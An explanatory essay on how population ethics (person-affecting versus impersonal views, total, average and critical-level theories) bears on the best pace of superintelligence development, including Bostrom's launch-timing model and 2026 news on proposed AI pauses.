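# Existing People or All Future Generations: How Ethics Changes the Preferred Pace of AI Development

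## The choice between faster and slower AI, and two ways of counting people

The pace of AI development is how soon companies and governments build much more capable AI and put it into wide use, including any delay they choose. Whether that pace should be faster or slower depends on both facts and ethics. The ethical part depends on whether we count only the people who exist now (or will exist whatever anyone decides), or also everyone who might live later if humanity survives.

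Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a page they keep up to date with United Nations figures, put deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or roughly 172,600 a day. Most of these people die of age-related or other medical conditions, and AI that was much better at biology than any human researcher might save many of them. The same AI might also kill everyone if its developers lost control of it or someone turned it into a weapon. Faster development would bring new treatments to people who would otherwise die before they arrived, while slower development would give researchers longer to find out whether the AI is safe and to fix it if it isn't.

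The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Without surgery, the patient's chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. Surgery could kill the patient or give them many more years in better health. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might have a fatal heart attack first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the common one with Russian roulette because people will go on dying even if they don't build the AI. The comparison leaves out future generations. A patient who dies in surgery loses their own life, whereas a failed launch of AI would also mean that all later generations never exist. The two ways of counting people differ in how much weight they give that second loss.

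### What "pace" covers, and who can change it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same definition and notes that the field has not agreed on one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that roughly matches humans across all cognitive tasks. The boundary between the two is blurry, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on where it lies.

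Launch is the moment when superintelligence goes into full use. There may never be such a moment, because companies release AI in stages and the economy adopts it gradually. Bostrom assumes a single date to make the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the main points to carry over to messier cases.

The launch date depends on how long it takes to build the AI and how long developers pause before using it. If research takes five years and developers then hold the finished system back for one, it launches after six years. Six years of slower research with no pause would lead to the same launch date, but the pause gives safety researchers a year to work with the finished system before launch.

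Bostrom thinks the research phase is harder to change than a pause at the end, since it depends on how difficult the technology is and on investment driven by competition. A few company leaders or officials might be able to decide on the pause. Governments could act on either part. Roussel and colleagues model two rival states that each either race or pause, and each suffers if the other's AI gets out of control. People who work at the leading AI companies have the most direct influence, but in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 of them wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

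### Terms for weighing the risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if it didn't kill everyone. The catastrophe probability, p, is narrower because it covers only the chance that launching superintelligence at a given date kills everyone.

An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone means 820 million expected deaths, even though the actual number would be either zero or 8.2 billion.

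Life expectancy is also an expected value, the average number of years that people in a group have left. Bostrom takes global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, subtracts the median age of a little over 30, and rounds to 40 years for the average living person. This underestimates the years remaining, because people who have already reached 30 live past 73 on average, but it is close enough for comparing futures where people live for decades with ones where they live for centuries.

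Discounting means giving a benefit less weight because it comes later. At a rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life fifty years from now counts less than a quarter as much as a year lived today. The discounting here reflects only impatience. Bostrom accounts separately for the chance that a person won't live to enjoy the benefit, treating it as a risk of death.

### A ten-year delay, counted twice

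Suppose the choice is between launching superintelligence today and launching it in ten years. The risk figures are invented, and the other assumptions are deliberately simplified. A launch today has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and ten more years of safety work would reduce that to 5 percent. A successful launch immediately stops people from dying. If deaths continue at the 2025 rate, 630 million of today's 8.2 billion people die during a ten-year wait (a slight overcount, since some of the dead would be children born after today). If humanity survives, 132 million children are born each year, as in 2025, for the thousand years after that decade.

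| | Launch today | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Living people who die during the wait | 0 | 630 million |
| Living people expected to die in a catastrophe | 820 million | about 380 million |
| All expected deaths among the living | 820 million | about 1.01 billion |
| Later people expected to exist | 118.8 billion | 125.4 billion |

On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. In the debate about AI timing, those are usually the people alive now. Someone who holds this view can stop at the third row. The delay results in about 190 million more deaths among people now alive, so on this view the launch should happen today.

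On the impersonal view, the good lives that an outcome contains count in its favour, whoever lives them and whether or not they exist yet. Someone who holds this view reads the last row as well. The delay adds 6.6 billion expected lives there, some 35 times what it costs among the living, so the launch should wait. (Discounting would change the scale of this a lot. At 3 percent a year, those 6.6 billion lives would count for only about 160 million.)

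Both views are easy to caricature. People who hold the person-affecting view can regard extinction as a horror because it would kill everyone alive, but they don't count the further loss of the generations that would have followed. People who hold the impersonal view fully count the 630 million people who die during the wait, but judge that the possible loss of all future generations outweighs those deaths. Each view also has several versions, which differ, for instance, over how to count children who will be born whatever anyone decides.

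The table counts deaths, and it treats a death at 90 the same as a death at 9. Counting years of life would be more usual, but whether that changes much depends on what the medicine can do. Most of the people who die in the next ten years will be old. If AI only cured their diseases, each of them would gain a few years. If it reversed ageing, an 85-year-old who lived to see the launch might gain as much as a teenager, and a delay would lose far more years of life.

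### Disagreeing about values and disagreeing about facts

The two views can favour the same launch date if the example's assumptions change. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and ten years of work would halve it. Launching today would then cause 1.64 billion expected deaths among the living, against about 1.39 billion with the delay, so someone who cares only about existing people should also want to wait. Or suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and stays there however long the researchers work. Delay then doesn't help later generations, and people die during it whom an earlier launch could have saved, so both views favour launching today. Less effective medicine also strengthens the case for waiting. With the original risks, if a successful launch would prevent only half of the deaths in the coming decade, waiting is better even for the living, with 1.01 billion expected deaths against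 1.10 billion.

Two people can agree completely about ethics and still disagree about whether AI should be developed faster or slower, because they disagree about the facts. Evidence about AI could resolve that disagreement, but no experiment will show whether people who don't exist yet should count.

People disagree widely about the facts, including the size of the risk. Roussel and colleagues report that the median forecast of human extinction is often around 5 percent, and that, in data from over 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a global ban, regard catastrophe as almost certain. At a probability that high, one hardly needs to count future generations to oppose a launch, so we can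 infer little about people's ethics from their support for a ban.

How fast safety improves is a separate dispute. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, changed his position on this as the technology changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who shared all of Amodei's values but doubted that researchers would learn much in that time could see no reason to wait.

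Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom expects large benefits from superintelligence itself, but doubts that AI just short of it would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide. If weaker AI did produce effective anti-ageing therapies, the case for hurrying to superintelligence would be much weaker, because more people would live to see a later launch.

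People also disagree about what would happen after a pause. The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of AI development staying stopped for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. A pseudonymous writer on the same forum, wolajacy (2026), argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investment momentum. A pause would scare investors off, and the resulting "AI winter" could mean that superintelligence never arrives. Grace's argument seems stronger if "never" is meant literally, since investors have come back to AI after earlier winters. But a thirty-year gap would matter to most people now alive, and Grace's point about forgetting doesn't rule that out.

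### Why the question is live in late 2026

Until recently, this debate was mostly about machines that nobody was close to building. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI now also speeds up the research that produces the next AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes some 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers also can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most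 of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the doubling is even roughly right, the time before launch is shrinking, and keeping the same number of years for safety work would require a deliberate slowdown.

Proposals for a pause in AI development now range from two weeks to an open-ended ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026,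 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX said they agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). US President Donald Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge.

The first concrete steps are small. On November 30, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. On the same day, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, but it didn't say where the first limit should be. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares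 the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but is offering to slow down slightly. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would be a much bigger change. At the 2025 rate, 63 to 126 million people would die in that time, and nobody knows how many of them an earlier launch would have saved.

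## Deciding who counts: the main views in population ethics

Arguments about whether future people count began with the question of whether we ever have a duty to have children. Population ethics grew out of that question and studies choices that affect how many people ever live, or who they are. The pace of AI development could affect both. In the examples below, each person has a number for how good their whole life is for them. Zero marks the point where a life stops being worth living, and a negative number means a life of suffering that is worse than no life.

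### Making people happy and making happy people

A common objection to utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever leads to the most happiness, was that it would require people to have as many children as possible, so long as the children were happy on balance. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Jan Narveson (1967) replied that the classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible. This means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, a rule that people can follow without having children.

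Suppose ten people each have a happiness of 1, and a couple among them could have a child with a happiness of 2. The child would raise the general happiness, measured as an average, from 1 to about 1.09 without making any of the ten happier. Narveson compares this to a king who tells his subjects that their happiness is about to increase because the kingdom is annexing a city of very happy Martians. We also can't say that being born makes the child happier, because the child did not exist before and so had no earlier state to compare with.

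In 1973 Narveson put the idea into a slogan, which Greaves quotes in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field: we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". He had already applied the idea to the survival of humanity in his 1967 paper, where he asks whether a universe with people in it is morally better than one without, and answers that it isn't. We may well prefer the universe with people, but he regards that as a matter of taste. If that is right, the absence of later generations adds nothing to the moral loss from a failed AI launch.

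Narveson did think we have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable. A duty to prevent suffering can only be broken if someone suffers. A couple who knowingly have a miserable child have failed that child, but if they decide against having a happy child, there is nobody they have failed. Philosophers use the name "the asymmetry" for the view that bad future lives count against an outcome but good ones don't count for it.

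### How a delay changes who is born

Parfit (1984) showed in *Reasons and Persons* that the slogan faces a problem when a choice affects who exists. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm cell, so a child our parents conceived a month earlier or later would have been someone else. In the chapter on *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

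Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child now instead of waiting several years. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham supposes that this child will have a life worth 5, while a child she had later would have a life worth 10. Most people think she should wait. But if she waits, the first child will never exist, and a life worth 5 is still worth living, so having that child now isn't worse for the child. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying what is wrong with her choice if an outcome can only be worse by being worse for somebody.

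Parfit himself thought it makes no difference whether the better-off people would be the same people. In his example, a government can afford only one of two medical programmes. The first tests pregnant women and treats a condition that would otherwise disable the child. The second tests women before they conceive and asks those with a different condition to wait two months, by which time it will have gone away. Each programme would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year, but the first would cure 1,000 children, while the second would lead to 1,000 different children being born. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, and would have chosen the second if it worked in a few more cases.

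A change in the pace of AI would also change who is born, because people would take different jobs, meet different partners and conceive children at different times. Parfit estimated that a century or two after a major policy choice, nobody alive would have existed under the alternative. A company might rush the launch of an AI system with a flaw that does no damage for 300 years and then kills thousands of people. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a community chooses a risky policy on nuclear waste and an earthquake centuries later releases radiation that kills people at about the age of 40. These people have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had chosen the safer policy. The risky policy therefore isn't worse for any of them, yet it clearly has a bad effect. Parfit thought this case alone was enough to refute the view that a choice can't have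 a bad effect if it is bad for no one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, however, the philosopher David Boonin accepts that such choices aren't wrong. Boonin thinks they seem wrong because a low quality of life usually means that somebody has made a person worse off, and we find it hard to keep in mind that here nobody has. But for most people the feeling persists even after they understand the problem, which makes his explanation less convincing. Other philosophers say that a choice can harm or wrong people without making them worse off. On that view, the victims of the flawed AI would have a complaint. Parfit doubted that they would, because they would regret dying young but not the decision to which they owe their lives.

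### Total, average and critical-level views

The impersonal views avoid the non-identity problem because they don't depend on whose wellbeing it is. If *n* people ever live and their average wellbeing is *w*, the three main ones measure the value of an outcome like this:

- Total view: *n* × *w*
- Average view: *w*
- Critical-level view: *n* × (*w* − *c*), where *c* is a fixed level that a life must exceed before it makes the outcome better

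Suppose there are 10 billion people with lives worth 100, and another 10 billion are added with lives worth 40. On the total view this is an improvement, because the total rises from 1,000 billion to 1,400 billion. On the average view it is worse, because the average falls from 100 to 70. On a critical-level view the result depends on the critical level *c*. With *c* at 20 the value rises from 800 billion to 1,000 billion, and with *c* at 50 it falls from 500 billion to 400 billion.

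The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. Ten billion lives worth 100 each add up to 1 trillion, so 1.1 trillion lives worth 1 each would have a higher total. Parfit, who found this conclusion very hard to accept, compares the larger population to a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop of milk but together hold the most milk.

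The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it can favor adding a person who suffers over adding people with good lives. If ten people have lives worth 100 each, adding ten people with good lives worth 50 lowers the average to 75, while adding one person whose life is worth −10 lowers it only to 90. Critical-level views have the same problem, which Greaves discusses as the Sadistic Conclusion. With *c* at 20, adding ten decent lives worth 10 lowers the total value by 100, while adding one life worth −10 lowers it by only 30.

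On the average view, how bad extinction is depends on how good future lives would be compared with past ones. If *N* people have already lived, with an average wellbeing of *a*, then adding *n* more at level *w* changes the average by *n*(*w* − *a*)/(*N* + *n*). When *N* is much larger than *n*, this is close to *n*(*w* − *a*)/*N*, which ranks outcomes as a critical-level view does with *c* set at the past average. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves a more general result: with a large enough background population that our choices don't affect, many non-additive views come to rank outcomes as some additive view does. Most people in history had short, hard lives, so anyone who holds the average view and expects AI to make life much better should see extinction as a serious loss. The agreement between the average and critical-level views weakens if the future would contain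 far more people than the past, because each further person then barely changes the average.

The Repugnant Conclusion therefore has less bearing on AI than one might expect. People who want to slow AI development for the sake of future generations usually have good lives in mind, and losing a future of very good lives is bad on all three impersonal views, as long as *c* isn't set too high. Someone can reject the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion and still think extinction would be much worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

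### Versions of the person-affecting view

The simplest person-affecting view is presentism, on which only people who exist at the time of the decision count. It is also the easiest to use in a calculation about AI, since we know roughly how many people are alive and how old they are. But Greaves finds few, if any, serious defenders of it among philosophers. If two futures have equally many people, none of them born yet, and one future is full of bliss and the other of torment, a presentist has to call them equally good. For the same reason, a presentist would be indifferent to whether AI led to a brutal dictatorship that began after everyone alive today had died.

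Necessitarianism counts only the people who will exist whichever option we choose. Unlike presentism, it covers a baby due next month. But a decision about the pace of AI soon affects when people conceive, and therefore who is born, so necessitarianism covers fewer and fewer of the people born later. If one of the options would cause human extinction, necessitarianism covers nobody who would be born after that point. Necessitarians therefore reach nearly the same answers about AI as presentists.

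Actualism counts everyone who does or will actually exist. Which option it favours can therefore depend on which one we take. Suppose an early launch leads to future people with lives worth 60, and a later launch leads to different people with lives worth 100. If we launch early, the first group is actual, and an actualist judges the early launch better because those people would never have existed after a delay. If we wait, the second group is actual, and the same reasoning favours having waited. Actualism therefore gives little guidance before the decision.

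Philosophers use "wide" in two different senses to describe their views. On a wide view in Parfit's sense, causing someone to exist can benefit that person. Parfit thought it defensible either to believe this or to deny it. If it is true, survival would benefit the people who come later, and extinction would prevent those benefits. He later suggested that one outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. This view is still about benefits to people, but it can make extinction nearly as bad as it is on the total view.

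The other sense comes from the philosopher Teruji Thomas, and Thornley also uses it in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. A wide view of this kind pairs up different people across two outcomes and compares each pair as if they were one person. The 14-year-old's possible children form a pair, so she should have the one whose life would be worth 10. On a narrow view she may have either. If one outcome contains more people than the other, the extra people have no partner, and their good lives give us no reason to choose that outcome.

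Several of these views can include the asymmetry. On a symmetric view, the wellbeing of extra people doesn't count, whether their lives are good or bad. Thornley points out that, on such a view, it is wrong to make a small sacrifice to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. Most recent versions are asymmetric for this reason.

The table below shows what each view implies about four possible results of a faster or slower pace. In the second column, the future people would have good lives, and "no loss" means no loss beyond the deaths of people who already count. In the third, a delay means that different people are born, the same number but better off. In the last, everyone who suffers is born after the decision.

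| View | A living person dies waiting | Extinction prevents future people | Delay changes who is born, for the better | A bad future contains suffering lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Bad | No loss | No gain | Doesn't count |
| Necessitarianism | Bad | No loss | No gain | Counts only for people who would exist either way |
| Actualism | Bad | No loss if it happens | Depends on who is actually born | Bad if it happens |
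| Wide, being created can benefit | Bad | Bad | Gain | Bad |
| Wide by pairing, with the asymmetry | Bad | No loss | Gain | Bad |
| Narrow, with the asymmetry | Bad | No loss | No gain | Bad |
| Total | Bad | Bad | Gain | Bad |
| Average | Bad | Bad if their lives would be above average | Gain | Bad, unless the average is even lower |
| Critical-level | Bad | Bad if their lives would be above the critical level | Gain | Bad |

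(The average here covers everyone who ever lives. Parfit notes that if it covered only the people left alive after we act, we could raise it by killing all but the happiest.)

### Why "person-affecting" doesn't settle the speed

All nine views count the death of someone who was waiting for a cure, so the case for speed has some force under each of them. The person-affecting views disagree about nearly everything else. In the earlier example, a ten-year delay led to about 190 million more expected deaths among the living, so a presentist would launch today. If launching today also carried a 1 percent chance of a future in which 100 billion people have lives worse than nothing, and ten years of work would halve that chance, the delay would prevent 500 million expected lives of suffering. A presentist would still launch today, because none of those people exist yet. Someone who accepts the asymmetry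 would probably wait, unless they thought a death now was much worse than a whole life of suffering.

They also disagree about how much the living may give up so that others can exist. Thornley sorts views into soft, hard and very hard, using an example in which Nicholas has a life worth 100. Creating Vivianne, who would have a very good life, would reduce the worth of his to 99. Soft views permit creating her if her life would be good enough, but don't require it. Hard and very hard views forbid it. Someone with a soft view could therefore accept a delay that leaves living people worse off but makes later generations more likely to exist. Someone with a hard view couldn't accept the delay for that reason, and would need to show that it benefited the living or reduced future suffering.

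The difference between hard and very hard views appears when creating Vivianne also means creating Mana, whose life would be worth −1. On a hard view, a good enough life for Vivianne can make up for Mana's, but on a very hard view it can't. The difference matters a great deal for human survival, since any long future will contain some people whose lives aren't worth living. If good lives can never make up for theirs, a long enough future is worse than extinction, even after counting the deaths of everyone alive. Few people who like Narveson's slogan would want to accept this conclusion. Thomas has worked out both soft and hard versions of the asymmetry that avoid it.

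### Can adding a person be neutral?

Narveson's slogan is that adding a happy person is neutral. The philosopher John Broome showed that "neutral" can't have its most obvious meaning here, which is that the world with the extra person is exactly as good as the world without. Suppose one person could be added to a population, with a life worth either 5 or 100. If both additions leave the world exactly as good as it was, the two resulting worlds must be exactly as good as each other. But the second is clearly better, because the same person is better off and nobody is worse off.

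One reply is that the larger and smaller worlds aren't comparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. David Heyd and Ralf Bader have defended views like this. Greaves objects that it leaves too much unranked. If adding a single person would turn everyone else's life from bliss into hell, the result is surely worse, but we couldn't say so on the simplest version of the view.

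It seems more promising to stop ranking worlds and ask instead what we may or must do. On this view, in a choice between having a happy child and having no child, either is permissible. Broome's argument doesn't apply, because two permissible options needn't be equally good. The drawback is that whether we may do something can depend on what else we could have done.

In Meacham's theory, for example, the harm an option does to a person is the gap between their wellbeing under that option and the most they could have had under any available option. An option is permissible if no other option does less total harm. People who never exist suffer no harm, but creating someone with a life worse than nothing does harm them, because not existing would count as zero. Meacham also pairs up as many people as possible across outcomes and treats each pair as one person, so the 14-year-old does 5 units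 of harm by having her child now and none by waiting. The pairing also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If the choice is between ten people at 100 and a vast population at 1, choosing the vast population does 99 units of harm to each of its ten members who are paired with the original ten, or 990 in all, while choosing the ten does none.

We can apply the theory to a simplified choice about humanity's future. In one outcome, the present generation live out their lives and nobody comes after them. In another, the present generation fare the same and later generations live at 60. Neither outcome harms anyone, so both are permissible. But if there is also a third option, in which equally many later people live at 100, choosing 60 harms each later person by 40 units. That choice becomes impermissible, while letting humanity end is still permissible. It seems very odd that the option of a better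 future should rule out a good one but still allow extinction. The philosopher Jacob Ross calls this the problem of improvable life avoidance.

Meacham and some others think that dependence on the available options is a strength. If morality is about what we do to people, it makes sense for someone's complaint to depend on what else we could have done for them. That seems right when we could easily have given an existing person more, but it is much less convincing as a reason to prevent a person from having a good life at all.

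*A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), also by Thornley, considers a choice between creating Amy with a life worth 1 and creating Bobby with a life worth 100. A narrow view allows either. If we could also create both, each with a life worth 10, creating only Amy would seem wrong because she could have had 10, and creating both would seem wrong because Bobby could have had 100. Adding the option of creating both would then make it wrong to create only Amy, even though we shouldn't choose the added option. A narrow view can avoid this only by permitting one of the two worse options, which Thornley argues is also implausible. Wide views require us to create Bobby in the original choice. They face a difficulty when we decide about Amy and Bobby on separate occasions, since we might then reach in two steps an outcome that we aren't permitted to choose in one.

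### Why should bad lives count if good ones don't?

The asymmetry also needs a defence, because it treats happiness and suffering so differently. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) argues that our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on those people existing. He compares this to promising, as Narveson had in 1967. We have a reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make more promises just so that we can keep them. Likewise, we fall short of what we owe someone if we create them with a miserable life, but we owe nothing to people we never create.

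This gives the asymmetry a principled basis, but its implications depend on what we owe people. If we owe everyone the best possible life, hardly any child's life could meet that standard, and it would be safer never to have a child. Narveson saw this and concluded that we have no such duty, only duties about misery. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer thinks that no attempt to defend the asymmetry succeeds, and concludes that we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

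Thornley's other argument imagines an operation that splits one person into two, each of whom remembers the original life and continues it. Person-affecting views are supposed to spare us from making great sacrifices to create huge numbers of barely happy people. But suppose an existing person could split into a huge number of successors, each with a life barely worth living. If those lives count as the person's own future, we may have to make the same great sacrifices to bring them about. Thornley argues that if defenders adjust the view to prevent this, it no longer tracks what is good for particular people. Because the operation is not possible today, our intuitions about it might be unreliable. Parfit rejected a similar excuse for the Repugnant Conclusion, arguing that we can test a principle on cases that are merely beyond our technical means. I think the argument about Amy and Bobby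 is more damaging, because it requires only a choice about whom to create.

### The impossibility theorems

Parfit hoped that someone would eventually find a theory without any of these problems, which he called Theory X. There are now proofs that no such theory exists, if it has to satisfy certain conditions that each look hard to deny. A simple case shows how they work:

1. Start with 10 billion people whose lives are worth 100.
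2. Add 990 billion people whose lives are worth 1, without affecting anyone else. They are glad to be alive and they hurt nobody, so this doesn't seem to make things worse.
3. Now give all 1,000 billion people lives worth 2. Total wellbeing rises from 1,990 billion to 2,000 billion, and everyone is equal, so this seems better than step 2.

If the original population were better than the one in step 3, it would also be better than the one in step 2. But we agreed that step 2 didn't make things worse. So ten billion excellent lives are no better than a thousand billion lives that are barely worth living, which is very close to the Repugnant Conclusion.

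Saying that adding the 990 billion people made things worse does little to resolve the conflict. Gustaf Arrhenius, whose thesis *Future Generations* (2000) describes an adequate theory as surprisingly elusive, has proved theorems that replace the assumption in step 2 with a condition against preferring to add suffering people over happy ones. He has also proved versions about what we ought to choose, so people who reject ranking whole outcomes face much the same conflict.

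Philosophers have responded by giving up different conditions. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer argue that we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion, because our intuitions about very large numbers and barely good lives are unreliable. Others deny that we can always compare two populations, or that wellbeing works like a scale of numbers. Meacham rejects the assumption that the ranking of two options stays the same when a third becomes available.

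The theorems weaken a common argument against the total view, though they don't show that the view is true. Every known theorem includes a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it, and Greaves notes that the total view satisfies all the other conditions. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) argue in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that the conclusion is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal. Someone who wants to leave future generations out of decisions about AI therefore can't rely on the Repugnant Conclusion alone, but also needs to say which of the other conditions they would give up.

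## Finding the best launch date for people alive today

Anyone who counts only the people alive now still has to decide how long those people should wait for superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom starts with a one-line calculation and adds complications one at a time. He judges outcomes by how many more years today's people can expect to live and, in later versions, also by how good those years are. This is roughly presentism, which Bostrom defends only as something that might be part of the truth about ethics.

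### Launch now or never

The first calculation compares launching today with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average living person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is 0.05 to 0.08 percent. At a constant 0.07 percent, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

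If launching kills everyone with probability p, the average person can expect (1 − p) × 1,400 more years of life. That is more than the 40 years they could expect without the launch as long as p is below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to those 40, perhaps because it cured diseases but did not slow ageing, p would have to be below about 33 percent. That limit would rise to 67 percent if each of the 60 years were also twice as good as a year today.

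Many readers took the 97 percent as a recommendation. Bostrom replied to one of them that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable, since the calculation only shows when a launch raises life expectancy. The calculation also leaves out the option of launching later. At a risk of 90 percent, launching today gives an expected 140 years, compared with 40 without a launch. But if safety work could cut the risk by a tenth each year, waiting 15 years would give about 800.

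### When waiting makes the launch safer

The timing model needs four numbers. Two are mortality hazards, the yearly chance that a living person dies. Before launch this is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and after a successful launch it is m₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent. The third is p₀, the catastrophe probability if launch happens today. The fourth is the safety progress rate g, the fraction by which a year of work reduces that probability. In continuous time g becomes r = −ln(1 − g), and the risk after t years is

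p(t) = p₀e^(−rt)

If launch happens at time t, a living person can expect this many more years:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part counts the years before launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

Suppose g is 10 percent, so that r is about 0.105, and the risk now stands at 50 percent. Safety work is then removing about 5.3 percentage points of risk a year, which adds about 74 expected years (5.3 percent of 1,400), and a person who waits also lives through that year. But they have a 2.5 percent chance of dying during the year and missing a 50 percent chance of 1,400 years, an expected loss of 17.5 years. Waiting is therefore clearly better. As the risk falls, each year of work removes fewer percentage points, and a person who dies early misses a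 launch that was more likely to succeed. At a risk of about 18.6 percent, the expected gain and loss from waiting another year are equal, at 28.5 years each.

This is the launch threshold, p\*. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the general formula, and the best delay t\* is the time it takes the risk to fall that far:

p\* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk is already below the threshold, launching at once is best. With 10 percent progress a year, the best delay is about 8 months if the starting risk is 20 percent and 9.4 years if it is 50 percent.

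The delay matters much more with a starting risk of 50 percent than with one of 20 percent. From 50 percent, waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. From 20 percent, waiting 8 months raises it from 1,120 years to just under 1,121. The model favours an early launch only very weakly in this second case, because waiting five years would reduce life expectancy by only about 2 percent and lower the risk at launch from 18.6 percent to 11.8. One reader of Bostrom's post recomputed the model for people willing to sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, and found that they would wait 11 years.

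### Why both fast and slow progress favour an early launch

The rate of safety progress has a surprisingly large effect on the threshold. The table shows the threshold at six rates, along with the best delay for three starting risks.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch threshold | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
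| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

The longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress in reducing risk. If progress is very slow, people die while waiting and the risk barely falls. Very fast progress makes the threshold for launching strict, but the risk soon falls below it. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, the longest delay is about 9.6 years, at a progress rate of roughly 7.5 percent a year. If progress is slower than about 2.3 percent a year, it is best to launch immediately.

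This means that a short delay can go with very different levels of danger. With progress at 50 percent a year, people wait four years and then launch at a risk of 3.4 percent. With progress at 1 percent a year they launch today at a risk of 50 percent, because they have no better option. (Anyone checking these figures against the original should know that one entry there is wrong. For a starting risk of 95 percent and 1 percent progress, the formula gives 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

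### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as a year today. Bostrom next discounts later years at 3 percent a year, which lowers the threshold to 15.1 percent. The best delay grows to about 2.6 years if the starting risk is 20 percent, and to 11.3 years if it is 50 percent.

Discounting has a much bigger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At a 3 percent discount rate, 1,400 years of life count as about 33, and the 40 years people can already expect count as about 18. The potential gain falls from 35 times the potential loss to less than twice, and the limit on acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

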